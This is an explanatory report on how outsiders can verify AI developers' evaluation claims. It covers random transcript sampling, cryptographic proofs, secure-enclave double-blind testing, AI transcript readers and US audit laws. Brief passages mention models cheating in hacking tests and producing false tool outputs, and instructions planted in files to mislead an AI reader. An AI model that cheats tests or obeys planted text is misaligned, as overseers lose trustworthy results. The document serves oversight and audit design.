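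No developer is known to have used NoCherry for evaluation transcripts, so the following example is hypothetical. A developer is about to run a hacking test with 1,000 attempts on a new model. METR, UK AISI, CAISI and a university each operate a server. METR and the developer agree on a name for the audit, a 10% sample and a requirement that all four servers provide receipts.

After the last attempt, the developer creates a folder for each attempt, including those that crashed. Each folder contains the transcript, the score, the settings and the intended solution, which reviewers need to recognise cheating. The developer commits to all 1,000 folders. It also records in the commitment's notes the score it intends to publish (60%) and the number of attempts it started, so it can't quietly change either figure later.

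A few seconds later, the servers return receipts that identify the same 100 folders. The developer gives these folders to METR in confidence. Readers can use the receipts to check which 100 folders the random value selected, and METR can confirm that it received exactly those. The public has to trust METR's reading of the transcripts but doesn't have to trust METR to choose them.

METR can also use the sample to check the score. If only 40% of the attempts had passed, 100 random transcripts would include 60 or more passes less than once in 10,000 draws. If METR sees something odd, it can ask for more transcripts from the same commitment. NoCherry labels extra transcripts separately, so the developer can't add flattering ones to the random sample.

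The choice of operators matters because METR and the two institutes depend on developers for access to models, so they might be reluctant to accuse a developer of cheating. The university has less to lose, as would a regulator such as the EU AI Office. However, every additional server is another possible point of failure. If each of the four is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 4% of honest audits will find at least one server unreachable.

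### TRUCE: the auditor chooses

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler method two years earlier, also to let outsiders check private tests. The owner of the test commits to each question and answer, the auditor picks item numbers at random, and the owner opens those items. An auditor who checks 100 items and finds no fault can conclude that at least 95% of the test is good, because if more than 5% of the items were faulty, 100 random ones would all be good less than 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰).

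TRUCE's method needs no servers, no public random value and no deadline measured in seconds. If the EU AI Office wanted transcripts for its own use, it could get a commitment and then choose the numbers itself. NoCherry is worth the extra trouble when the result has to convince people who don't trust the auditor, since they can't tell whether the auditor chose the numbers at random.

Rajore and colleagues also point out that an owner could show the auditor a good test and then use a bad one to evaluate models. They propose giving the same commitment to the auditor and to the companies whose models are tested, and requiring proof that the evaluation used the committed questions. A developer could similarly commit to the transcripts of a careful run and publish a score from another. In the illustration, METR's check of the score would expose a large mismatch, but it would probably miss a difference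 of two or three percentage points.

### Proofs of proximity: the owner does most of the work

An auditor may want to verify a score without reading the records behind it. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how an auditor can do this with little work, using the help of a model owner it doesn't trust. In a basic version, the auditor picks a random set of test inputs, and the owner runs the model on all of them and reports whether each one passed or failed. The auditor checks that the average matches the claimed score, then repeats the owner's work on a small random subset of the inputs.

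This is efficient because the average can be far off only if many marks are wrong. If the owner's marks overstate the score on these inputs by five percentage points, at least 5% of the marks must be wrong. An auditor who rechecks 59 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. To estimate the score to within five points without the owner's help, the auditor would need about 385 evaluations. If the auditor wants to detect an error of size g, the owner's work grows in proportion to 1/g², while the auditor's grows only in proportion to 1/g.

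Couteau and colleagues also use public random values. If a program generates the test inputs, a lottery result or a drand value can determine which ones it produces. The owner evaluates the model on these inputs once, and any number of auditors can then check the result with little work. The parties have to fix the model, the program and the scoring rule before the value comes out, for much the same reason that a NoCherry holder has to fix its list. Otherwise, the owner could train the model on the inputs.

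The protocol saves less work with data from real users, because the auditor has to collect the full set of inputs itself, though it still needs to evaluate only a few. With generated inputs, the result applies only to the kind of inputs the program produces, which may differ from what people ask a model in practice.

Scoring is also difficult because two graders often disagree about whether an answer is harmful or useful. The method still works as long as g is more than twice the graders' average disagreement. If they differ by two percentage points on average, the auditor can detect only errors of more than four points.

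Proofs of proximity are still theoretical, and Couteau and colleagues don't claim to offer a finished auditing system. The proofs also let an auditor check less than transcripts would. If a test rejects correct solutions, as many in SWE-bench Verified do, the owner and the auditor will apply the same faulty rule and agree on a misleading score. An auditor who reads transcripts might notice the fault.

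### Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluations

NoCherry can't establish which model produced a transcript, but a zero-knowledge proof of an evaluation can, without revealing the model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents the first general system for this. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and a proof that a model with those weights reaches the stated score on a public test. A customer can later challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the same weights. Such a challenge could have exposed Together AI's unannounced switch to a newer DeepSeek model.

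The system was too slow to be practical, and South and colleagues themselves called it "extremely slow". For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes), and each token the model generated needed its own proof. An answer of 1,000 tokens would have taken 32 days on one machine, although several machines could have shared the work.

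The technique has improved a lot since then. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate that a proof for a text of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second. The order matters, as it does in NoCherry, so the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts.

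However, Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, rather than timing complete proofs of real evaluations. Their method suits tests that score how well a model predicts a given text, whereas an agent in a hacking test runs commands and reacts to the results. The transcripts that METR read at OpenAI often ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens would take much longer than the roughly three days implied by a rate of 131 seconds per 512 tokens, because the most computationally demanding part of the calculation grows with the square of the text's length.

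Even a proof that took little compute to produce would not replace samples. It could establish that a particular model scored 60%, but it would be just as valid if ten of the passes had come from cheating. A developer could combine the two methods by proving which model it had tested and opening a random sample of the transcripts.

### Omissions, false identities and refusals

A NoCherry sample can't reveal runs that the holder left off its list, a problem Karamuk and colleagues leave to the audit's organisers.

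One partial remedy is to register each run before it starts. A project called PRML similarly records the metric, pass threshold, dataset and random seed before an evaluation, and an independent service certifies the date. PRML already works with Inspect, but according to its funding page on Manifund, it can't yet connect this record to evidence from the run itself. The founder was seeking $30,000, mostly for that connection and a stable specification, and had raised nothing. Even a finished version would not detect a run that the developer never registered.

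False identities are easier to deal with. Anyone can create a new signing key for free, so a holder could make draws under several keys and present the best one. This works only if the reviewer accepts whichever key the holder presents. There are few large AI developers, and each could publish a single official key for all its audits. The video benchmark will similarly limit each institution to one invited participant.

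Repeated audits can also expose most of a private test. If the owner reveals a new random 10% of the same set of questions at each audit, outsiders will have seen about 65% of the set after ten audits. New evaluations produce new transcripts, but these often contain the same questions, so developers would still need to limit who reads them.

The protocol can't force a holder to open the selected items. A developer might refuse because a transcript contains instructions for an attack or a customer's private data, or because it shows the model cheating. The reviewer can't tell which reason applies, so Karamuk and colleagues recommend counting every missing item as a failure. Financial auditing standards treat items that an auditor can't examine in a similar way. Developers with a genuine need for secrecy could let a vetted reviewer read the transcript on their premises.

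Making exceptions would be risky. In the example with ten bad transcripts among 1,000, a random sample of 100 contains one bad transcript on average. If the reviewer let the developer withhold one transcript without penalty, the chance that the reviewer would see no bad transcripts would rise from 35% to about 74%.

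## Testing Gemini inside a sealed computing environment

Developers that withhold transcripts and evaluators that withhold questions may both have good reasons. If a government institute tests a model through the developer's ordinary online service, the developer receives every question and may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. The institute could ask for a copy of the model instead, but few developers would hand over weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. In August 2026, Google let two outside organisations test a Gemini model using a method that aims to keep both the questions and the weights secret.

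Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a mutual privacy problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. A privacy problem exists if what the model's owner wants to keep private (P_M) overlaps with what the evaluator needs to know or use (R_E), as when the evaluator needs to run secret weights. The problem is mutual if the evaluator's private information (P_E) also overlaps with what the owner needs (R_M). For example, the owner may want to know what the evaluator's secret code will do with the weights.

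Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements mostly neglect the evaluator's interests. For instance, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, partly because testing it through OpenAI's own service could have exposed the fully hidden questions.

### The participants

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, which Google had made generally available in July 2025. The prompts came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute separately tested the model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

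The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, software for running joint computations on data that the participants don't share. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the tests for Google and suggested that the method would be particularly useful for cybersecurity tests and for government evaluators.

### How a chip vouches for its software

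Both tests took place in a secure enclave on Google's cloud. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the chip creates a temporary key when such an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk. Even if the cloud company inspected the memory or disk, it would find only encrypted data.

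The chip also proves which software is running. The system computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware to the application. The chip then signs a report of these hashes, called the hardware attestation, with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

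Before sending any data, an evaluator gives the enclave a fresh random number and checks that it appears in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The evaluator can use this key to set up an encrypted connection to that particular enclave.

A matching hash shows that the software is a particular version, but it doesn't show what the software does. To find that out, someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and get the same hash. This works only with "reproducible builds", in which the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Then even one honest outsider can expose a substitution by building the program and getting a different hash.

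All this protects one user from the cloud company, but a model test has two users who also want protection from each other. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could both inspect a program that compares the balances, names the richer person and then deletes everything. Once the attestation confirmed that the enclave was running that program, they could safely send in their balances.

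Google and AVERI had a harder problem because the programs can contain secrets. Google's code for running Gemini might reveal how the model works, and an evaluator's code might reveal its grading method. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code from the other. A companion tool, syft-restrict, checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of the listed functions can send data out of the enclave, so each side can approve the other's hidden code without reading it.

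### From code approval to results

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, while the evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party requests a hardware attestation.
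4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the prompts, so that each can write code that will work with the other's.
5. Each party uploads its code, with any redactions, and its private data.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the output to whichever party they agreed should receive it.

In the AVERI test, only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, and its staff graded them.

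| | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Google's code for running the model | Yes | In part | No |
| Prompts and answers | No | Yes | No |
| Safety results | Confidential report from AVERI | Yes | No |

The Singapore institute had the same protection. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google couldn't see either set of prompts and answers.

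The pilot demonstrated a method, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe Gemini is. AVERI's report to Google contained qualitative findings and some small-scale numerical results, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, and nobody published a score. Google also had no way to check AVERI's grading, so it couldn't have pointed out the mistake if AVERI had marked a harmless answer as dangerous. AVERI could solve this by showing Google a few randomly chosen prompts and answers afterwards and retiring those prompts from the benchmark.

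AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free credits to use models from several companies, including Google DeepMind.

### Cost, delay and the 2024 trial

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the graphics chip they used, not from measurements in the pilot. The main delays came from legal agreements and code review. The technical report doesn't specify how long either took.

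In an earlier trial, in 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI used PySyft to run a small test in an enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that preparing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, or about 4%. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure connection.

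Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI risked anything in their 2024 trial. It used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's secret questions. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it. In 2026, by contrast, Google's security and legal staff had to accept the risk to a commercial model, and MLCommons had to risk prompts that would lose much of their value if they leaked.

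### Google's part in the chain of trust

The 2024 trial had stronger safeguards in one respect, because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. In 2026 Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. The usual argument for trusting an enclave is that the cloud company and the chip maker have little reason to conspire against a customer. That argument is weaker if the cloud company is also the party the customer needs to keep the data from.

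AVERI couldn't fully check the software either. Running Gemini using only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's proprietary code remained outside the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. The enclave's operating system has public source code, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds because private signing keys go into them. A dishonest Google might therefore have been able to hide a way of copying the prompts.

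There is no sign that Google did this. It would have been a strange risk to take for some test questions, because Google sells the same enclaves to customers who need confidentiality. The pilot also protected well against accidental leaks. Prompts sent through an ordinary service can end up in a log and later in training data, but the pilot's prompts were encrypted whenever they were outside the enclave. If a test has military or intelligence value, though, an evaluator would be wise to ask to run it on another company's cloud. Google might refuse, because it would have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre.

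Enclaves also have hardware weaknesses. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a similar prototype on Amazon's cloud, lists several attacks. In a side-channel attack, someone infers a secret from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes. Memory aliasing makes the chip treat two addresses as separate when they lead to the same memory. When researchers discover a flaw, evaluators can stop accepting attestations from the affected versions, but this won't recover a secret that has already leaked.

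Model size is another obstacle. The pilot used one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 of these chips for its weights alone. Traffic between chips also creates new side channels, because its timing may reveal something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues say their next goal is large groups of encrypted chips, so the method is not yet ready for the biggest models.

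### A model that reads the transcripts

The same equipment could help with requests for samples. The transcripts would stay with the developer, a language model in an enclave would read them, and the reviewer would receive only the model's answers to agreed questions. A trusted person could read them instead and would probably be better at noticing anything unexpected, but hardware can't limit what that person remembers.

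*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype of such a reader, built at ARIA, a British government research agency. The owner of the files hashes each one and signs the hash of the whole list. The owner then starts the reader in an enclave. The reader is an AI agent whose code both sides can inspect. The reviewer checks the attestation and sends a question. The reader can list, search and open the files, and the software stops the audit if a file doesn't match the signed list. The reader can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a filter blocks everything else.

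The owner and the reader also keep a running hash of their exchange:

H₀ = hash of (the file list's hash, the session details)

Hᵢ = hash of (Hᵢ₋₁, request i, reply i)

Both sign the result as they go. If either of them later altered one reply, every hash after it would change.

Limiting the number of questions keeps the reviewer from reconstructing the files. Each answer is one of four options, so it carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. Forty questions therefore reveal at most 80 bits, about ten characters of plain text, which is far too little to copy a transcript. But a reviewer could use one question to learn a valuable secret, such as whether the company uses a particular training method, so the developer would want to see the questions in advance.

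Rowstron tested the prototype on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the public code as private. The reader checked five properties of each, such as whether the code implemented the system in the paper. As a control, Rowstron also gave the reader the wrong code for a paper, and reports that it told the right code from the wrong code. The result is encouraging, but a mismatch between a paper and its code may be easier to spot than subtle cheating in a transcript.

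In the invented test with 200 samples, a reviewer could find the exact number of cheating runs with eight true-or-false questions, first asking whether there were more than 100, then more than 50 or 150, and continuing to narrow the range. The AI reader would have to examine all 200 transcripts to answer, but Rowstron suggests a limit of about 50 file requests per question. The reviewer would also have to trust the AI reader's judgement. CAISI's staff could check what their AI readers reported, but Rowstron's reviewer never receives an explanation, because the software encrypts the reader's full reasoning so that only the owner of the files can open it. A developer could use that record to contest a false finding of cheating and stay silent about errors in its favour.

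The files can also contain text that manipulates the reader, such as an instruction to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that the reader can't avoid such text and relies on the signed record to deter the owner from planting it. The record is a weaker deterrent for evaluation transcripts, because the tested model may have written the text without the developer's knowledge. It also helps only if someone can make the developer reveal it, as the European Commission perhaps could under Article 91.

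Rowstron's system can have a small open model read the files inside the enclave or send material to a more capable outside model, such as GPT or Gemini. The prototype uses an outside model that the owner of the files prefers. An AI developer is unlikely to send secret transcripts to a competitor, and a reviewer shouldn't let the developer's own model judge them, so an open model inside the enclave seems the best choice even if it is less capable.

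### An "auditor in a box"

A related design, the "auditor in a box", allows more flexible answers than true or false. The two sides write and sign a plan that specifies the data, the exact prompts and code, and the permitted output. An open model in the enclave then carries out the plan. In one example, a user uploads chat messages, and an AI company may learn only what share of them concerns work.

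The design also has an appeals process. If the reader wrongly flags something, the accused party can correct the data or propose another question that would clear up the mistake, and the enclave checks the new evidence. The plan can also list several models and have the enclave pick one at random, so that a planted instruction would have to work on all of them to succeed reliably.

A public demonstration runs example plans in a real enclave, but it isn't fit for real secrets. Anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data, and no determined attacker has tested its security.

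Fixed questions are poor at uncovering problems nobody has thought of, such as the false tool outputs that METR at first missed at OpenAI. The design therefore combines the enclave with evaluators inside the company. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, could work out that it matters whether the company trains on its models' written reasoning, then set up a check that reports one "yes" or "no" each week. The team would have to come back regularly to make sure the check still covered the real training system.

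### Was it the model that customers use?

The enclave in the Gemini pilot ran whatever weights Google loaded into it. Trask and colleagues don't describe comparing them with the weights used to serve Google's customers. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer may have a reason to switch versions, since a model that does well in a safety test may be less useful commercially. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would reveal nothing about its design. But a developer could give two different models the same ID, so a hash of the weights would be better evidence that the tested and deployed models match.

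An enclave can compute such a hash. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclaves, describes a design by the policy organisation Pour Demain that also lets auditors study a model's internal workings, with 33% to 38% more computing in tests. Tinfoil says auditors would know they had the correct weights, but this requires a reliable record of which weights are correct. For a commercial model, that record would have to come from the service customers use.

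A proposal from August 2026 would create one in three steps:

- The developer publishes a hash of each version it releases, as part of the model's name.
- It runs the evaluations for the system card in an enclave, which records the complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and the attestation.
- It deposits a copy of the model with a third party, for release under conditions fixed in advance, such as when public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the hash and repeat the tests.

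This would be a big improvement on an ordinary system card, because the developer couldn't edit the transcripts after the run and the score would be tied to one exact set of weights. If the enclave's software recorded every attempt, including crashes, the developer also couldn't drop samples from that run. But the developer could still publish the best of several runs unless it had to register each one in advance. According to MINT Research, Meta tested 27 private models on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, and each of them could have had a valid hash and attestation.

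Customers would also need proof that they were using the published version. The developer could serve them from enclaves and give each an attestation, but not all AI hardware supports this. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 reports learning at an October 2025 workshop that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not support it.

Another option is to save some answers from the public service and rerun the prompts on the hashed model in an enclave. An exact comparison requires the model to give the same answer every time, but different chips and server loads can change how numbers are rounded, and a tiny difference may eventually change a word. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid rerunning the prompts but are still too slow for long transcripts.

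The developer also has to decide what the hash should cover. Customers use a system that includes the model's weights, hidden instructions, safety filters and settings for how long the model reasons. If the hash covers only the weights, the developer can weaken a filter without changing the hash. If it covers everything, even a trivial update produces a new hash, and someone has to judge whether the old test results still apply.

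## American audit laws and what auditors may see

Google volunteered for the double-blind test of Gemini, and METR can work inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. A law could give outsiders access without the company's consent. Illinois, California and New York passed or finalised laws in 2026 that affect outside checks of AI developers, but only Illinois makes companies hire an auditor. None of the laws mentions transcripts or individual samples.

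### Four laws in three states

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that California and New York had already imposed transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers, and that Illinois added a yearly independent audit. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on audits on 9 September: SB 813, which concerns organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

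| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who does the audit | A third party that the developer chooses | A registered auditor, if a company wants an audit | Not applicable |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | Criteria for verifiers by 1 January 2028; registry by 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2027 |
| Records kept | The audit report, until five years after the model's deployment ends | The auditor's report and supporting documents, for 10 years | Information redacted from published documents, for five years |
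| Auditor's right to evaluation records | "All materials reasonably necessary" | None | None |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted audit report | Details of the auditors, but not their reports | Summaries of the developer's risk assessments |
| Maximum penalty for the developer | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | None | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |

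Illinois and New York define a large frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue, including its affiliates', above $500 million. This computing threshold is ten times the EU's.

### What an Illinois auditor could demand

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer complies with Section 10, which requires it to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", meaning its procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

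The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. An auditor would have two good arguments that this includes transcripts, though a developer might argue that policies, approvals and test reports are enough to tell whether it followed its framework. First, Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it is hard to know whether a summary of test results is misleading without looking at some of the tests. Second, the act calls for audits that meet "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where auditors routinely check a sample of individual transactions against the accounts.

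The auditor seems to have the better argument, but nobody can test it until the audits begin in 2028. A developer could also avoid the dispute by deleting its transcripts. The act requires the developer to keep the audit report and anything it redacts from published documents, but doesn't require it to keep test logs.

Even when a developer gives an auditor the transcripts, it can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Someone who reads 59 long transcripts without taking notes will struggle to compare them. An auditor who can't load transcripts into its own software can't search thousands of them for cheating the way CAISI searched its old logs.

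The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The report must describe the auditor's method and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor read any transcripts.

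An employee who knew that the company had hidden transcripts from the auditor could report this to the state's attorney general. The act protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents when they make such reports to state or federal authorities or to certain people within the company, but not when they report to the auditor. This gap could matter a lot, since OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October in a dispute over their contacts with outsiders.

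Refusing an auditor's request would cost a developer little. The act doesn't list refusal as a separate violation, though the attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary records isn't the audit the act requires. The first penalty can't exceed $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the act covers. The European Commission can fine a developer 3% of its revenue.

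### What New York dropped and California left optional

As passed in 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests. A 2026 amendment removed this rule by replacing the article that contained it with one that resembles the Illinois act without its audit requirement. The final text requires developers to publish summaries of their assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part, but readers cannot reconstruct the individual samples from a summary.

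New York's act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and that office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could, for example, try to make developers report how many runs of an evaluation they started and how many samples they discarded.

California's laws regulate the auditors more than the developers. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which need expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. But SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire one. Companies may still choose to, because SB 813 makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A company that wants an audit mainly for use in lawsuits has little reason to ask for a thorough one.

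According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and one for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum.

From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a check of a benchmark score may not count. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must disclose any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to the auditor. If a developer refused to hand over transcripts that the auditor needed, the auditor would have to report the refusal. However, the report goes to the company that commissioned it, and the law doesn't require the company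 to publish it.

### The accord and the proposals in Washington

No federal law requires these audits. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that signed it and then denied its auditor a transcript would face no legal penalty under it.

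Congress may eventually go further. DLA Piper cites a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, as evidence that other lawmakers are considering independent audits. The bill that Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November would instead have the National Security Agency review certain models before release.

Illinois lets a developer meet its audit requirement by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. Among other conditions, the federal standard must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A voluntary accord is unlikely to qualify.

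### A company that passes the audit with a wrong score

Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois act as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. That description is accurate for companies' conduct, but an auditor can verify that a company followed its procedures without verifying that its test results are correct.

Suppose a company's framework requires a hacking test with 200 attempts before each release. If the model succeeds in more than 50% of them, the company must add safeguards. Its new model succeeds in 82 attempts, or 41%. A safety committee reviews the result, approves the release without the extra safeguards and publishes an accurate summary of the test report.

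The following year, an auditor finds that the test took place before the release, that the committee kept minutes, and that the published score matches the internal one. The auditor concludes that the company followed its framework.

The transcripts would have shown that in 40 of the 118 failed attempts, the test computer lacked a software package the model needed, so those attempts were not a fair test. Without them, the score is 82 out of 160, or 51%, which is above the threshold. The company released the model without safeguards that a properly run test would have triggered.

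Nobody lied, and the company may not have broken the Illinois ban on misleading statements, because the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor who read 14 random transcripts would have had about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the 40 spoiled attempts, and the error messages would probably have helped the auditor find the rest.

Conversely, a company might run an excellent test a week after releasing the model, and so fail a compliance audit even though its score was accurate. Readers of an audit report therefore need to know whether the auditor checked for compliance or accuracy.

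### AVERI's assurance levels and the Evaluator Forum's standard

AVERI has proposed four assurance levels to show how rigorous an audit is. They range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. At the highest level, an auditor would almost certainly have to read individual samples and control how they are selected. At the lowest level, an auditor could plausibly rely much more on documents and interviews, which would not have exposed the missing software package.

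If Illinois auditors stated a level in their reports, readers could tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Stating how many transcripts the auditor read and who picked them would be more informative, because two audits at the same level could differ on both.

AEF-1, a standard from a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Such conditions matter most when an evaluator runs its own test and already has every transcript. They would also help an auditor negotiate access to a developer's records, but a general promise of adequate access is as open to dispute as the words "reasonably necessary" in Illinois. The standard would be easier to enforce if it named specific records, such as a complete list of runs and a random sample of transcripts.

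### Should audits be compulsory?

The best reason to make audits compulsory is that the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. In METR's Frontier Risk Report, a company could withdraw before publication without readers learning that it had taken part. MLex (2026) reports that policymakers are increasingly unwilling to let AI companies assess themselves when their own agents can behave in ways the companies don't expect. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit" and expects more rules to follow California's.

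Supporters often compare AI audits with financial ones. At a hearing on AB 1405 reported by Citizen Portal, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". The comparison supports reading samples more than it supports the kind of audit in AB 1405, because most investors would expect a financial auditor to look at invoices, not just check that the company had an accounting manual.

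Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told the same hearing that the bill was "premature" because there were no objective standards for AI audits or for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without such standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust". The final law partly reflects her objection, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only where suitable ones exist.

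Her objection is strong against audits that certify a model as safe, because the science for that is immature, but much weaker against audits that check a reported result. An auditor can count the passes in 200 transcripts, ask what happened to the crashed runs or notice a missing software package without any new science. Lawmakers could start with these checks while experts argue about the harder ones.

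Another difficulty is that in Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the findings, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable auditor the next year. California has stricter rules for auditors and their staff. For example, registered auditors can't assess their own work, and their staff can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it.

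Free resources can also make an auditor dependent. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points to the free OpenAI credits that METR used in its Hugging Face investigation. It contrasts this with Europe, which appointed 60 independent experts in June. Illinois could adopt a similar approach by building on the fee it already charges large developers to cover the cost of administering the act. The legislature could raise the fee, pay auditors from it and let a state agency assign them.

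California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The upper figure is as large as CAISI's reported annual budget, and it would pay for administering the scheme, not for reading transcripts.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. An Illinois auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and METR needs six people for its work inside Anthropic alone. METR could take on an Illinois audit while still refusing money from AI companies, because the act allows payment but doesn't require it, but it probably couldn't audit every developer. The act's thresholds should keep the number of audits small, but many may go to large accounting and consulting firms,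 which have far more experience checking procedures than reading transcripts from hacking tests.

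## How a routine request for samples could work

When the Illinois audits begin in 2028, an auditor and a developer may have to argue over whether transcripts are "reasonably necessary". They could avoid most of that argument by agreeing beforehand on who hands over what, and by when. No developer appears to follow a complete procedure for such requests, but most parts of one exist.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model on 500 hacking tasks, with 20 attempts at each, which produces 10,000 transcripts. The model succeeds in 3,000 attempts, or 30%. The developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards at a success rate of 40%, so the developer plans to release the model without them. An outside reviewer wants to know whether the model would also have scored below 40% on a properly run test.

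### Eight steps from the test to the published outcome

| Step | Who is responsible | Time limit to agree | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record every attempt in a standard format | Developer | As each action happens | Crashed or embarrassing attempts leave no trace |
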